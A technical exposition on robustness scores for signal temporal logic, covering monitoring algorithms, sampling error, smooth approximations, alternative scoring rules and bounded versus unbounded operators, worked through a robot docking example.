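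Fainekos and Pappas prove that the size of ρ never exceeds the true distance to violation when a formula is satisfied, or to satisfaction when it is violated. The estimate is therefore conservative, but it can be far too small. For example, the formula (x ≥ 0) ∨ (x < 0) is true for every x, so no run violates it and the true distance is infinite. But at x = 0.1 the two parts have robustness 0.1 and −0.1, and ρ is the larger of these, 0.1.

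The same thing happens with formulas that people would write in practice. Suppose a robot in a corridor must stay in view of at least one of two cameras, one covering positions from 0 to 3 m and the other from 2 to 5 m. At 2.5 m the robot is 0.5 m inside each range, so the "or" has a robustness of 0.5 m. But the robot would have to move 2.5 m to leave both ranges. The rule for "or" uses the distance to the edge of whichever range the robot is deeper inside, but the robot violates the requirement only when it is outside both. Fainekos and Pappas give an example of this form in which the estimate is half the true distance. Here the engineer can avoid the problem by writing the requirement as a single range from 0 to 5 m, which is logically equivalent but has different robustness.

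The same can happen with U. Fainekos and Pappas consider a signal with two samples, 1 and 0.5, and the formula "between 1 and 2 until at least 0 and below 1". The first sample is on the edge of the range from 1 to 2, so its margin there is 0, and the rules give the whole formula robustness 0. But if the first sample drops slightly, it enters the second range and the formula still holds, and the nearest violating signal is 0.5 away.

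For some formulas the estimate is exact. Fainekos and Pappas show this for satisfied formulas built only with "and" and G from predicates and their negations. Breaking one predicate at one moment violates such a formula, and the rules find the predicate and moment that need the smallest change. The estimate is also exact for violated formulas built the same way with "or" and F. The docking formula mixes F and G, but its estimate is exact on the docking run, since a dip of just over 0.1 m at 4 s violates the formula.

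Computing the true distance for formulas in general is much harder than applying the rules, which need one pass over the formula. For sampled signals, Fainekos and Pappas describe a method that lists every pattern of true and false predicates over the samples and checks which patterns satisfy the formula. The docking run at ten samples a second has two predicates and 101 samples, so the method would have to list 2^202 patterns, about 6 × 10^60.

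### The linear-time algorithm

The algorithm by Donzé and colleagues applies the rules to a recording. It has four main ingredients.

A recording gives values at certain times, and the algorithm joins them with straight lines. For each line segment, it stores the start time, and the value and slope at that time. All later steps also produce signals made of straight segments, so the output of one step can be the input of the next.

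*RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a monitoring library that adapts the 2013 algorithm but holds each sample constant until the next one arrives, instead of joining samples with straight lines. This can change the verdict. Suppose the log of the docking run has a sample every 2 s and the formula is F[0,7.8] (d ≤ 0.5). With straight lines, d is 0.32 m at 7.8 s and the robustness is 0.18. With constant pieces, d is still the 1.4 m sampled at 6 s, and the robustness is −0.9.

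**Recursion over subformulas.** The algorithm works outwards from the predicates, as a true-or-false monitor does, but computes a robustness signal for each subformula. For the docking formula, it computes the two margins, then the signals for F and G, and finally their minimum. For negation, it flips the sign of the values and slopes. For "and", it takes the lower of the two signals at each moment and adds a new point wherever they cross. If one margin rises from 0 to 1 while another falls from 1 to 0, their minimum peaks at 0.5 halfway through, where neither signal has a sample.

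**A moving maximum.** The value of F[a,b] φ at time t is the maximum of φ's robustness between t + a and t + b, a window that slides forward as t advances. If φ's robustness is linear between samples, the maximum is always at a sample or at one end of the window. Donzé and colleagues adapt a method by Daniel Lemire to avoid repeating most of the search for each window. It keeps a short list of candidates, which are the samples higher than every later sample in the window.

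Take the values 0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and a window of three samples:

| Values in the window | Candidates | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When a sample arrives, the algorithm deletes every candidate that is no higher than it from the end of the list, since the new sample will stay in the window longer. It then adds the new sample to the end. It deletes the first candidate when that one leaves the window. The first remaining candidate is the maximum. Each sample enters the list once and leaves it at most once, so the number of comparisons is at most about twice the number of samples, however wide the window is. The same algorithm can compute G, because G[a,b] φ is ¬F[a,b] ¬φ.

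**Rewriting until.** A timed until mixes a window with a condition on everything before it. The algorithm splits it into simpler parts:

φ U[a,b] ψ = F[a,b] ψ ∧ G[0,a] (φ U ψ)

The U on the right has no time bound. The F part requires ψ to be true at some moment between a and b. The G part requires φ to hold up to time a, and from there until some moment when ψ is true. If that moment is later than b, then φ has also held up to the moment between a and b when ψ is true, so the original formula is true.

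Two formulas with the same truth value can have different robustness, as in the camera example, so the split needs a proof. Suppose the two sides had different robustness on some run. Subtract a number halfway between the two values from the robustness of φ and of ψ at every moment. Both sides fall by that number, so one becomes positive and the other negative. By the sign theorem, one side would then be true and the other false. This is impossible, because the two sides have the same truth value for any φ and ψ, including the shifted ones. The argument doesn't work for (x ≥ 0) ∨ (x < 0), which is always true only because its two parts meet at 0. Subtracting a positive number from both margins opens a gap between them.

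The untimed until can be computed backwards from the end of the run. Bartocci and colleagues give a simple version for signals that are constant between samples. At the last sample the value is the smaller of the two margins. At each earlier sample there are two options: ψ happens now, which scores the smaller of the current margins, or φ holds now and the until continues, which scores the smaller of φ's margin and the value already computed for the next sample. The result is the larger of these two scores. For the docking run, with φ as c ≥ 0.3 and ψ as d ≤ 0.5, the six samples in the margin table give:

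| Time (s) | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ U ψ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The tight clearance at 4 s lowers the value for every earlier moment. At time 0 the value is 0.1, as before.

### What it costs

Computing each operator takes time proportional to the number of samples in its input, so for a fixed formula the total time is linear in the length of the recording. Donzé and colleagues compared their implementation in the tool Breach with an earlier program, DP-TaLiRo. On 100,000 samples, Breach computed a timed F in about 0.02 seconds and a timed U in about 0.23. DP-TaLiRo took 17 to 27 seconds for F, depending on the width of the window, and around 500 seconds for U. On 100 samples, about the length of a docking episode, DP-TaLiRo was faster for F, taking roughly 1 millisecond to Breach's 3, but still far slower for U.

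DP-TaLiRo fills in a table with a row for every sample and a column for every subformula, working from the last sample to the first. Koll and colleagues say the amount of computation is proportional to n·m·c, where n is the number of samples, m is the number of subformulas and c is the largest number of samples in any window. The candidate list removes the factor c.

In their worked example, a signal has the values 3, 11, −2 and −3 at times 0, 5, 7 and 10, and the formula is (x ≥ 0) U[4,9] ¬(x ≥ 10). Their table gives a robustness of 3, using an until that doesn't require the first condition to hold at the moment the second is met, here time 7. With the stricter until of Donzé and colleagues, which does require this, the same four samples give −1. Joining the samples with straight lines brings the result back to 3, because between times 5 and 7 the signal passes through values that satisfy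 both conditions. Anyone comparing scores from two tools therefore needs to check both how each defines until and what each assumes between samples.

The running time grows linearly with the number of samples, but not necessarily with the size of the formula. Each minimum can add crossing points, so the robustness signals can gain points as the calculation moves outwards through the formula. Donzé and colleagues construct formulas for which the number of points grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. In their tests on random formulas with 20 nested binary operators, the final signal had between a hundredth and more than 10,000 times the original number of points. They expect this to matter little in practice, because deeply nested temporal formulas are hard to understand and people rarely write them. The docking robot's formulas nest at most two temporal operators.

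### What happens between the samples

An exact calculation can give the wrong robustness if the recording misses part of the run. Suppose the robot logs its clearance only at 0, 8 and 10 s, and the values are 2.0, 1.2 and 1.6 m. G[0,10] (c ≥ 0.3) then gets 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, but the true value is 0.1 because the clearance fell to 0.4 m at 4 s. Joining the samples with straight lines doesn't help, since the lines never go below 1.2 m. The closeness theorem doesn't help either, because the line is at 1.6 m at 4 s, and the difference of 1.2 m from the true clearance is more than the computed margin of 0.9.

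If we know how fast the signal can change, we can bound the error. Suppose the clearance can't change by more than 0.4 m per second. In the 8 seconds between the first two samples, it could have fallen from 2.0 m to 0 at 5 s and recovered to 1.2 m. The three samples are therefore consistent with a collision, which would give the run a robustness of −0.3.

Fainekos and Pappas generalize this idea. Let E be the most the signal can change during one sampling step. Under certain conditions, the robustness of the continuous signal lies within E of the robustness computed from the samples. The samples must be evenly spaced, and the step must divide all the finite time bounds in the formula. The recording must also be longer than the formula's horizon by more than one step, unless all the windows start at 0. For U, the version computed on the samples must require both of U's conditions to hold at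 the moment of arrival.

The docking formula meets these conditions at ten samples a second. The faster of its two signals, d, changes by at most 0.6 m per second, so E is 0.06 m. One of the samples falls at 4 s, so the sampled robustness is 0.1. The true value must then lie between 0.04 and 0.16, and because that whole range is positive, the continuous run satisfies the formula. At two samples a second, the sampled robustness is still 0.1, but E is 0.3 m, so the true value could be negative and the samples are not enough to tell whether the run satisfies the formula. A run with a smaller margin therefore needs faster sampling.

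Fainekos and Pappas apply the bound to a simulated feedback system whose output must come within 0.25 of zero at some time between 6 and 8 seconds and stay there for 10 seconds. With a sample every 0.01 seconds, the computed robustness is 0.2379 and E is about 0.0485, so the true value lies between 0.1894 and 0.2864. The true value also cannot exceed 0.25, the largest margin any signal can have here. Since the lower end is well above zero, the output meets the requirement.

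Faster sampling can't always reduce the error to zero. In another of their examples, a signal has noise of up to 0.1 in either direction. Two readings can then differ by 0.2 however close together in time they are, so E never falls below 0.2. If a docking robot's clearance sensor were that noisy, no sampling rate would be high enough to prove a margin of 0.1.

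## Where the robustness value misleads, and the alternatives to it

Even with perfect sensors and fast sampling, ρ can be a poor guide for training. Its sign reliably shows whether a run satisfies the formula, but an agent that learns from ρ also learns from its size, which depends on one part of the formula at one moment and on the units the engineer chose.

### Masking

The docking run ends 0.2 m from the dock. If the robot rolled on until it touched the dock, the margin for d ≤ 0.5 would rise from 0.3 to 0.5, but ρ would stay at 0.1, because the clearance at 4 s would still have the smallest margin. Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024) call this "masking" in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures*. More clearance at every moment except 4 s would not change ρ either, and they call this effect across time "locality".

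Masking never changes the sign, so it does little harm when ρ is only used to judge finished runs. It matters much more early in training, when most runs fail. Suppose the robot gets no closer than 2 m to the dock and passes an obstacle at 0.1 m. The docking margin is −1.5 and the clearance margin is −0.2, so ρ is −1.5. A policy that gets equally close to the dock but keeps 1 m of clearance also scores −1.5. A policy that gets 10 cm closer by driving into the obstacle scores −1.4, which is better. Clearance can't be negative, so its margin never falls below −0.3, and a collision doesn't lower ρ unless the robot comes within 0.8 m of the dock.

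*On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) proposes a test, called shadow-lifting, for whether a score avoids masking. A score passes if, when all the parts of an "and" have the same nonzero score, raising any one of them raises the total. As *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) points out, every logic that defines "and" by a minimum or maximum fails the test. Removing masking therefore requires a different rule for "and". An easier step is to log the robustness of each part separately, which at least lets the engineer see the scores that the total leaves out.

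### Scaling

If clearance is measured in centimetres, the docking run's clearance margin is 10, so the docking margin of 0.3 determines ρ and the close pass no longer affects it.

Multiplying a margin by a positive number can't change its sign, so it doesn't affect whether a run passes, but it can change how failed runs rank. Suppose one robot never leaves its starting point and another docks but passes the obstacle at 0.2 m. With all distances in metres, they score −4.5 and −0.1, so training favours the robot that docks. If only clearance is converted to centimetres, they score −4.5 and −10, and training favours standing still.

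The margins in a formula about distance, speed and battery charge have no common unit. The usual remedy is to divide each margin by some reference size. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, rescale every signal to the range from −1 to 1. This requires knowing the signal's range, which Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization*, found hard to establish for robot arms because their workspace has complicated boundaries. Another option is to divide each margin by its threshold, which gives 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 0.1/0.3 ≈ 0.33 for the docking run.

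Either way, someone has decided how much docking distance is worth a centimetre of clearance. This is like choosing the penalty w in a hand-written reward, except that a bad choice here can't make a violating run score above zero.

Some papers list "scale-invariance" as an advantage of a score, meaning that multiplying all the parts by the same factor multiplies the total by that factor. The ordinary minimum already has this property, and it doesn't help when only one part changes units.

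### Flatness

At ten samples a second, the docking formula combines 202 margins, two for each of 101 samples. On the docking run, ρ equals the clearance margin at 4 s, so its derivative is 1 with respect to that margin and 0 with respect to the other 201. An optimiser that follows the gradient will adjust the robot's path at 4 s until another margin becomes the worst, and then the gradient jumps to that margin.

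With "or" and F, the robustness gradient improves only the option that is already best. If a robot may use either of two docks, the gradient steers it towards the nearer one, even if a wall stands in the way.

Some learning methods never differentiate the score. PI², the algorithm in Varnai and Dimarogonas's experiments, tries random variations of a policy and moves towards those that score better. Kinks in ρ don't hinder it, but flat regions do, because it can't choose between variations that all score the same.

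### Smooth approximations

The most common way to remove the kinks is the log-sum-exp approximation:

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) ln(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ))

min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ −(1/β) ln(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ))

Every value now contributes, and the largest (or smallest) contributes most. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) uses the approximation to train policies, with β controlling the trade-off between smoothness and accuracy.

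The approximate maximum is never too low, but it can be too high by up to ln(n)/β. The error is largest when all n values equal the same x, because the formula then gives (1/β) ln(n·e^(βx)) = x + ln(n)/β. For 100 samples and β = 10, the excess is 0.46. A robot that stays 0.9 m from the dock for the whole episode never comes within the required 0.5 m, so its docking margin is −0.4 at every sample, but the smoothed F gives it a positive score, 0.06.

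The approximate minimum errs in the other direction. On the docking run with β = 10, the smoothed score for G[0,10] (c ≥ 0.3) is about −0.10 instead of 0.1, so a safe run looks unsafe. With β = 100 the score is 0.098, which is close enough for most purposes, but a large β brings the flatness back. When Uzun and colleagues maximised a smoothed "and" of five values at a sharpness of 25, each step noticeably raised only the lowest value.

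An until formula is especially prone to false positives. If the robot passes too close to an obstacle before the window opens, that one violation can set the score of many candidate moments in the window, and log-sum-exp raises the overall score because those moments tie. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *SparseMax-∂STL* and demonstrate it on a simulated wheeled robot. They required the smoothed score to be nonnegative, but the optimiser returned a path that violated the specification.

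*A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020) gives one of several ways to restore the guarantee. It keeps the log-sum-exp minimum but replaces the maximum with a weighted average, in which each value x has weight proportional to e^(βx). The log-sum-exp minimum never exceeds the true minimum, and an average can't exceed the largest value, so neither approximation is ever too high. The method first rewrites the formula so that negation applies only to predicates, because negating a score that is too low makes it too high. A positive score then guarantees satisfaction, but a negative one doesn't guarantee violation, as the −0.10 for the docking run shows.

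Another fix is to subtract the worst-case excess, ln(n)/β, from the log-sum-exp maximum. When Damera and colleagues tested this on a robot arm and lengthened its task from 10 to 80 s, the violating samples' share of the gradient fell from 0.22 to 0.04, because the many harmless samples each received a small share. Their approximation gives exactly zero weight to samples far enough from the worst one. With it, the violating samples kept all of the weight at every length, and its error per operator has a bound that doesn't grow with the number of samples.

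The simplest safeguard costs almost nothing: train on a smoothed score and judge the finished runs with the exact ρ.

### Averages in place of the worst value

A smoothed minimum still depends mostly on the worst part. Mehdipour and colleagues replace the minimum with averages. If every part of an "and" has a positive score, they add 1 to each score, take the geometric mean and subtract 1. Otherwise, they take the ordinary average, counting positive scores as 0.

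If the two docking margins, 0.1 and 0.3, are already rescaled, their score is √(1.1 × 1.3) − 1 ≈ 0.20. Rolling on to touch the dock raises the second margin to 0.5 and the score to √(1.1 × 1.5) − 1 ≈ 0.28, so the score now reflects the closer approach. If the clearance margin were −0.2, the score would be (−0.2 + 0)/2 = −0.1, which still has the right sign.

The sign theorem still holds, but the closeness theorem does not. A score of 0.20 suggests that the run can tolerate a change of 0.2, but a dip of just over 0.1 m in clearance breaks the requirement. As the clearance margin shrinks towards zero, the score also approaches √1.3 − 1 ≈ 0.14, then jumps to 0 when the margin reaches zero.

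Averaging also changes what F rewards. F[0,10] (d ≤ 0.5) requires only a single moment at the dock, but its averaged score rises with the time spent there. An engineer who wants an early arrival may welcome this, though the formula doesn't require one.

Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no rule for "and" can have the right sign, be smooth everywhere, and give ρ when both parts equal ρ. If one part is 0 and the other is positive, the total must be 0, because it changes sign when the first part does. This holds whichever part is 0, so at (0, 0) the total has slope 0 along both axes. A smooth function would then also have slope 0 along the diagonal, but giving ρ when both parts equal ρ requires slope 1.

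Uzun and colleagues keep the sign and the smoothness. They use generalised means, a family that includes the geometric mean, with a small constant ε to round off the corner at zero. However, they lose the third property. With ε = 0.01, two parts of 0.1 each give a total of about 0.02.

Varnai and Dimarogonas's own score is not smooth at ties and, more strangely, can fall when one part improves. With their setting and one part at −1, raising the other from −0.5 to 1 lowers the total from −0.93 to nearly −1.00.

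Experiments don't settle which to use. Varnai and Dimarogonas trained a simulated robot to keep returning to two regions, 25 times with each score:

| Help during exploration | Minimum and maximum | Arithmetic-geometric mean | Their new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 48% | 60% |
| Weak | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Strong | 100% | 92% | 100% |

The percentages are the shares of training runs that found a feasible solution. Where the new score worked, it found a solution 20 to 25% faster than the ordinary ρ, but without help the ordinary ρ succeeded more often, with 21 successes to 15. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. The poor results of the averaged score are harder to attribute to chance. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that its jumps are the cause, and also think it rewards large gains in one part too much.

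Dhonthi and colleagues got a different ranking on a simulated robot arm that had to reach three regions on schedule. With Bayesian optimisation, 29.9% of trials satisfied the task under Gilpin and colleagues' score, 27.4% under Varnai and Dimarogonas's, and 12.7% under the ordinary ρ. With another optimiser, no more than 7% of trials satisfied it under any score, so the choice of optimiser mattered at least as much as the choice of score.

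### Tolerance to delay

Unlike the scores above, time robustness measures how far a run can shift in time before the verdict changes. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the longest τ for which the formula keeps its truth value at every moment from t − τ to t. The score is positive if the formula is true and negative if it is false. Looking back by τ is equivalent to delaying the run by τ.

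The docking run reaches the dock at 7.5 s, so F[0,10] (d ≤ 0.5) has a time robustness of 2.5 s. Calculating this requires values from before the start. Wang and colleagues, who train agents to maximise time robustness, use the initial state for these values. A delayed run then begins with the robot waiting safely at its initial position, with 2 m of clearance, so the run can be delayed by 2.5 s and still satisfy the whole docking formula. If the robot waits one second before setting off, its time robustness falls to 1.5 s, but ρ remains 0.1.

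Rodionova and colleagues call this version "right" robustness, while Wang and colleagues call it "left". A variant that Rodionova and colleagues call asynchronous lets each predicate shift in time by a different amount, which suits tasks where one robot may be late and another on time.

The sign theorem also holds for time robustness, with zero again inconclusive, but time robustness is no easier to optimise. If the docking robot stopped at 0.49 m instead of 0.2 m, its time robustness would still be 2.5 s, but at 0.51 m the formula would be false however early we started looking, and the value would be −∞. Masking can also still occur. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) gives an example in which one violated subtask dominates the time robustness even though the run completes the other.

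### Which scores keep the sign theorem

Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues, in *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic*, give conditions that make the sign easy to check. They split each score into a positive and a negative part and let the designer choose the function for each operator. For the positive part, "and" must return 0 whenever either input is 0, and "or" must return 0 when both inputs are 0. These conditions, along with matching ones for the negative part and the temporal operators, are enough for the sign theorem to hold. The minimum and the product qualify for "and", and the maximum and the sum qualify for "or". Log-sum-exp doesn't qualify for "or", because it returns ln(2)/β when both inputs are 0, which is about 0.07 for β = 10.

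| Score | If positive, is the formula true? | If negative, is it false? | Smooth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum (ρ) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Log-sum-exp | Not always | Not always | Yes |
| Log-sum-exp minimum with weighted-average maximum | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generalised mean with ε | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time robustness | Yes | Yes | No |

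The framework also exposed an error in a published "cumulative" score, which adds up values over time. For example, a signal with samples 1, 3 and −5 satisfies the formula (x ≥ 0) U[0,2] (x ≥ 2), because x is 3 at the second sample and was never negative before it. The formula's negation is therefore false, but the cumulative score adds the amounts by which the first and third samples fall short of 2, which are 1 and 7, and counts the total of 8 in favour of the negation.

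Such errors have practical effects, as Chen and colleagues found when they used different scores to search for violating runs in five simulated systems. Searches using the ordinary ρ found a violation in every system, while those using the cumulative score found none. Searches using a score of +100 or −100, which keeps only the sign of ρ, also succeeded in all five but took roughly 1.5 to 5 times as many simulations, so the size of ρ carries useful information despite its faults.

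### Averaging over many runs

Reinforcement learning maximises an expected value, so an agent trained on ρ maximises its mean over runs. The sign theorem doesn't apply to means.

Suppose one policy scores +5 on 60% of its runs and −1 on the other 40%. Its mean robustness is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.6. A second policy scores +0.5 on every run, for a mean of 0.5. Maximizing mean robustness would therefore select the first policy, even though it fails on 40% of its runs and the second never fails.

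The mean can mislead in the other direction too. A docking policy that scores 0.1 on 97% of runs and scores −4.5 on the other 3%, where it stays at its starting point, has a mean of about −0.04. Under the response formula from earlier, a run without an alarm scores +∞, so a single such run can make the mean meaningless.

If ρ has a maximum M, a positive mean gives a lower bound on the satisfaction rate. Violating runs contribute at most zero to the mean and satisfying runs at most M, so the satisfaction rate is at least the mean divided by M. For the docking formula, M is 0.5 because the distance to the dock can't be negative. A mean of 0.1 therefore guarantees only that at least 20% of runs succeed.

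The satisfaction rate measures how often the robot meets the requirement, and any report of results should give it beside the mean robustness. It can't replace the mean, because a policy that always clears the obstacle by a millimetre has the same rate as one that always clears it by half a metre, and only the second is likely to keep clearing it if the floor changes or a wheel wears down. The lowest scores, such as those from the worst 5% of runs, are also worth reporting.

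### What ten successes establish

A satisfaction rate measured on a few runs is uncertain. If a policy's true rate is p and its runs are independent, the chance of ten successes in ten runs is p¹⁰, which is 0.05 when p is about 0.74. Ten successes in ten runs therefore give a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 74% on the true rate, so the policy could still fail one run in four. With nine successes in ten, the bound falls to 61%.

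More trials help, but slowly:

| Trials, all successful | 95% lower bound on the satisfaction rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 25 | 89% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, n successes without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n.

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the conditions in which the robot will work. Ten runs from the same starting point give little evidence about other starting points. It also assumes that the engineer chose the policy before the trials. If 20 policies each have a true success rate of 74%, the chance that at least one of them succeeds in all ten trials is about 64%. An engineer who picks the policy with the best record therefore needs new trials to measure its success rate.

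## Which definitions of STL require a time bound, and what the bound provides

Counting successes requires a verdict on every trial. The docking formula can be decided within 10 seconds, because both of its operators have a time bound. A formula with an unbounded operator, such as F[0,∞) (d ≤ 0.5), may never be decided. This example is true if the robot ever reaches the dock, so a robot that is still on its way has neither passed nor failed. Published definitions of STL differ on whether they allow such formulas.

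### What the definitions allow

*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) describes STL as a logic "with a time bound required for every temporal operator", and gives this as a reason against using it for robot learning. That description is correct for the definition the paper cites, from *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010). There, both ends of every interval must be non-negative real numbers, which excludes infinity, so every interval has a finite end.

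The rest of that definition doesn't depend on the restriction, though. Donzé and Maler present their grammar as that of MITL, and the original MITL allows intervals that run to infinity. Three years later Donzé and colleagues, with Maler again among them, expressly admitted intervals of the form [a,∞) and left the robustness rules almost unchanged. Other definitions also differ:

| Definition | Intervals allowed | Finite bound required? |
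|---|---|---|
| The original STL, 2004 | Those of a bounded subset of MITL | Yes |
| Ničković, 2008 | Finite intervals, [a,∞) and (a,∞) | No |
| Donzé and Maler, 2010 | Both ends are non-negative real numbers | Yes |
| Donzé and colleagues, 2013 | [a,b] and [a,∞) | No |
| Bartocci and colleagues, 2018 | Any interval of non-negative real numbers | No |
| Bozkurt and colleagues, August 2026 | Ends are rational numbers or infinity | No |
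| Jagabathula and colleagues, September 2026 | [a,b], where both ends are real numbers | Yes |

So Li and colleagues were right about the definition they cited but wrong about STL in general, even in 2016. The disagreement also doesn't follow a trend, since the two 2026 papers give opposite answers only a month apart.

Jagabathula and colleagues say that their method handles the "full class" of STL, unlike methods limited to fragments of it. Their formulas can nest and combine all the usual operators, but only with finite intervals. The method needs finite intervals because it keeps the robot inside a tube, a region that changes over time, from time 0 to a fixed final time. A formula with no last relevant moment would need a tube that never ends. Many tools have a similar restriction for similar reasons, whichever definition of STL their authors prefer.

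STL's truth conditions and robustness rules also work for an infinite window. If the docking robot stayed where it is forever, F[0,∞) (d ≤ 0.5) would have robustness 0.3 and G[0,∞) (c ≥ 0.3) would have robustness 0.1, the same as with 10-second windows. Widening the window never lowers the robustness of F or raises that of G. Any run that satisfies F[0,10] (d ≤ 0.5) therefore also satisfies the unbounded version.

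An infinite window makes one difference to the score, which is that even a continuous margin can approach its supremum without reaching it. Suppose a robot slows down as it nears the dock, so that its distance d after t seconds is 0.5 + 4.5e^(−t) metres. The margin, 0.5 − d, is always negative but rises towards 0. F[0,∞) (d ≤ 0.5) is therefore false, but its robustness is 0, the one value that the sign theorem doesn't cover. With the window [0,10], the robustness is about −0.0002, which has the correct sign.

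Software for bounded formulas may use unbounded operators internally. For example, the linear-time algorithm rewrites a timed until using an unbounded until.

### What a run in progress can settle

If every operator has a time bound, a verdict is guaranteed by the end of the formula's horizon. Without a bound, the verdict may come at an unpredictable time or never. In the table below, an operator without an interval has the window [0,∞).

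| Formula | Can an unfinished run prove it true? | Can an unfinished run prove it false? |
|---|---|---|
| F (d ≤ 0.5) | Yes, on arrival | No |
| G (c ≥ 0.3) | No | Yes, at the first violation |
| F[0,10] (d ≤ 0.5) | Yes, on arrival | Yes, at 10 s |
| G[0,10] (c ≥ 0.3) | Yes, at 10 s | Yes, at the first violation |
| G (alarm → F[0,5] stopped) | No | Yes, 5 s after an unanswered alarm |
| G (alarm → F stopped) | No | No |

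Ničković calls a recording undecided if some ways of continuing it would satisfy the formula and others would violate it. A recording of a robot that hasn't docked yet is undecided for F (d ≤ 0.5), however long it is. Ničković observes that the longer we watch without seeing an event, the more we tend to believe it will never happen, but some doubt always remains.

F (d ≤ 0.5) is a liveness property, meaning that every finite recording has some continuation that satisfies it. A safety property is one whose every violation can be detected from a finite recording. Adding the interval [0,10] makes the formula a safety property, because a robot that hasn't docked by 10 s has failed.

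The last two rows of the table show that it matters which operator has the bound. A robot on permanent duty needs an unbounded G, so no recording can prove that it will always respond to alarms. If the inner F has a 5-second bound, a recording can still prove that the robot failed to respond in time. Without that bound, no recording can prove failure either, because the robot could still stop after the recording ends.

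### When the recording ends

A recording may end while the formula is still undecided, and someone may want a yes-or-no answer anyway. One solution is to give every operator a bound equal to the length of the recording. Ničković advises against this when the length isn't known in advance. He prefers to write G (c ≥ 0.3) without a bound and interpret it as "from time 0 until the recording ends".

The convention of Bartocci and colleagues for short recordings does the same for every operator by limiting each window to the part inside the recording. Computer scientists call the results a strong F, which requires the event to happen before the recording ends, and a weak G, which requires only that no violation has happened by then. Ničković explains that the opposite choice would be useless, because a weak F would be true of every finite recording, since the event could always happen later, and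 a strong G would be false of every one, since a violation could too.

The convention gives definite answers that more data could reverse. If the recording of the docking run stopped at 6 s, F[0,10] (d ≤ 0.5) would count as false, although the robot docks 1.5 seconds later. G[0,10] (c ≥ 0.3) would count as true, although the robot could still hit something.

PSL, a specification language used in chip design, keeps more of this information by distinguishing four verdicts, which Ničković describes:

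- A formula holds strongly if every continuation satisfies it. This is the verdict on F[0,10] (d ≤ 0.5) once the robot has docked.
- It holds if nothing has violated it and no required event is outstanding, but a later violation is still possible. This is the verdict on G[0,10] (c ≥ 0.3) at 6 s.
- It is pending if nothing has violated it but a required event is still outstanding. This is the verdict on F[0,10] (d ≤ 0.5) at 6 s.
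- It fails if no continuation can satisfy it.

For these two formulas, the strong-F, weak-G convention counts "holds" as true and "pending" as false.

With nested operators, the convention can fail a run that meets the requirement. For the response formula G[0,60] (alarm → F[0,5] stopped), suppose an alarm goes off at 59 s, the recording ends at 60 s and the robot stops at 62 s. The robot has until 64 s to stop, so it meets the requirement. But the shortened window for F contains only the last second of the recording, when the robot is still moving, so the formula counts as false. The convention can also pass a run without enough evidence, as with the robot that passed reach-and-stay because the recording ended just after it arrived. Recording for the full horizon, which is 65 s for the response formula, avoids both errors.

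A window that starts after the recording ends contains none of the recording. Under the convention of Bartocci and colleagues, G[20,30] (c ≥ 0.3) is therefore true of the 10-second docking run, and F[20,30] (c ≥ 0.3) is false. An engineer who trains an agent on 10-second episodes with G[20,30] in the formula would then get a perfect result for that part on every run. Donzé and colleagues instead leave a formula undefined if its window starts outside the recording, which is safer because it exposes the mistake.

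For windows that start inside the recording, their algorithm for an unbounded F also uses the strong interpretation. It works backwards from the end of the recording and keeps the highest robustness found so far. It starts from "false", which ranks below every real number, so an event after the end of the recording can't contribute to the score.

### Limits on the final score

Deshmukh and colleagues compute a lower and an upper limit on the final robustness of an unfinished run. The range between these limits, which they call the robust satisfaction interval, contains the score of every possible continuation of the recording. Unlike a single provisional score, it shows how much the rest of the run could change the result.

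The rules are the ordinary robustness rules applied to both limits:

- For a predicate at a moment already recorded, both limits equal the margin.
- For a predicate at a future moment, the limits are the lowest and highest margins that the signal could ever have.
- Negation changes the sign of both limits and swaps them.
- For "and" and G, the new lower limit is the lowest of the lower limits, and the new upper limit is the lowest of the upper limits.
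- For "or" and F, the new limits are the highest of the lower limits and the highest of the upper limits.

At 6 s, the docking run has 4 seconds left, and we first assume that d and c could take any value in that time. The final robustness of F must then be at least −0.9, the best docking margin so far, and it has no upper limit because the robot might still get closer. The final robustness of G can be at most 0.1, the worst clearance margin so far, and it has no lower limit. The robustness of the whole formula can't end above 0.1 either.

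| Recorded up to | F[0,10] (d ≤ 0.5) | G[0,10] (c ≥ 0.3) | Docking formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | −3.3 or more | 0.9 or less | 0.9 or less |
| 4 s | −2.1 or more | 0.1 or less | 0.1 or less |
| 6 s | −0.9 or more | 0.1 or less | 0.1 or less |
| 8 s | 0.3 or more | 0.1 or less | 0.1 or less |
| 10 s | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

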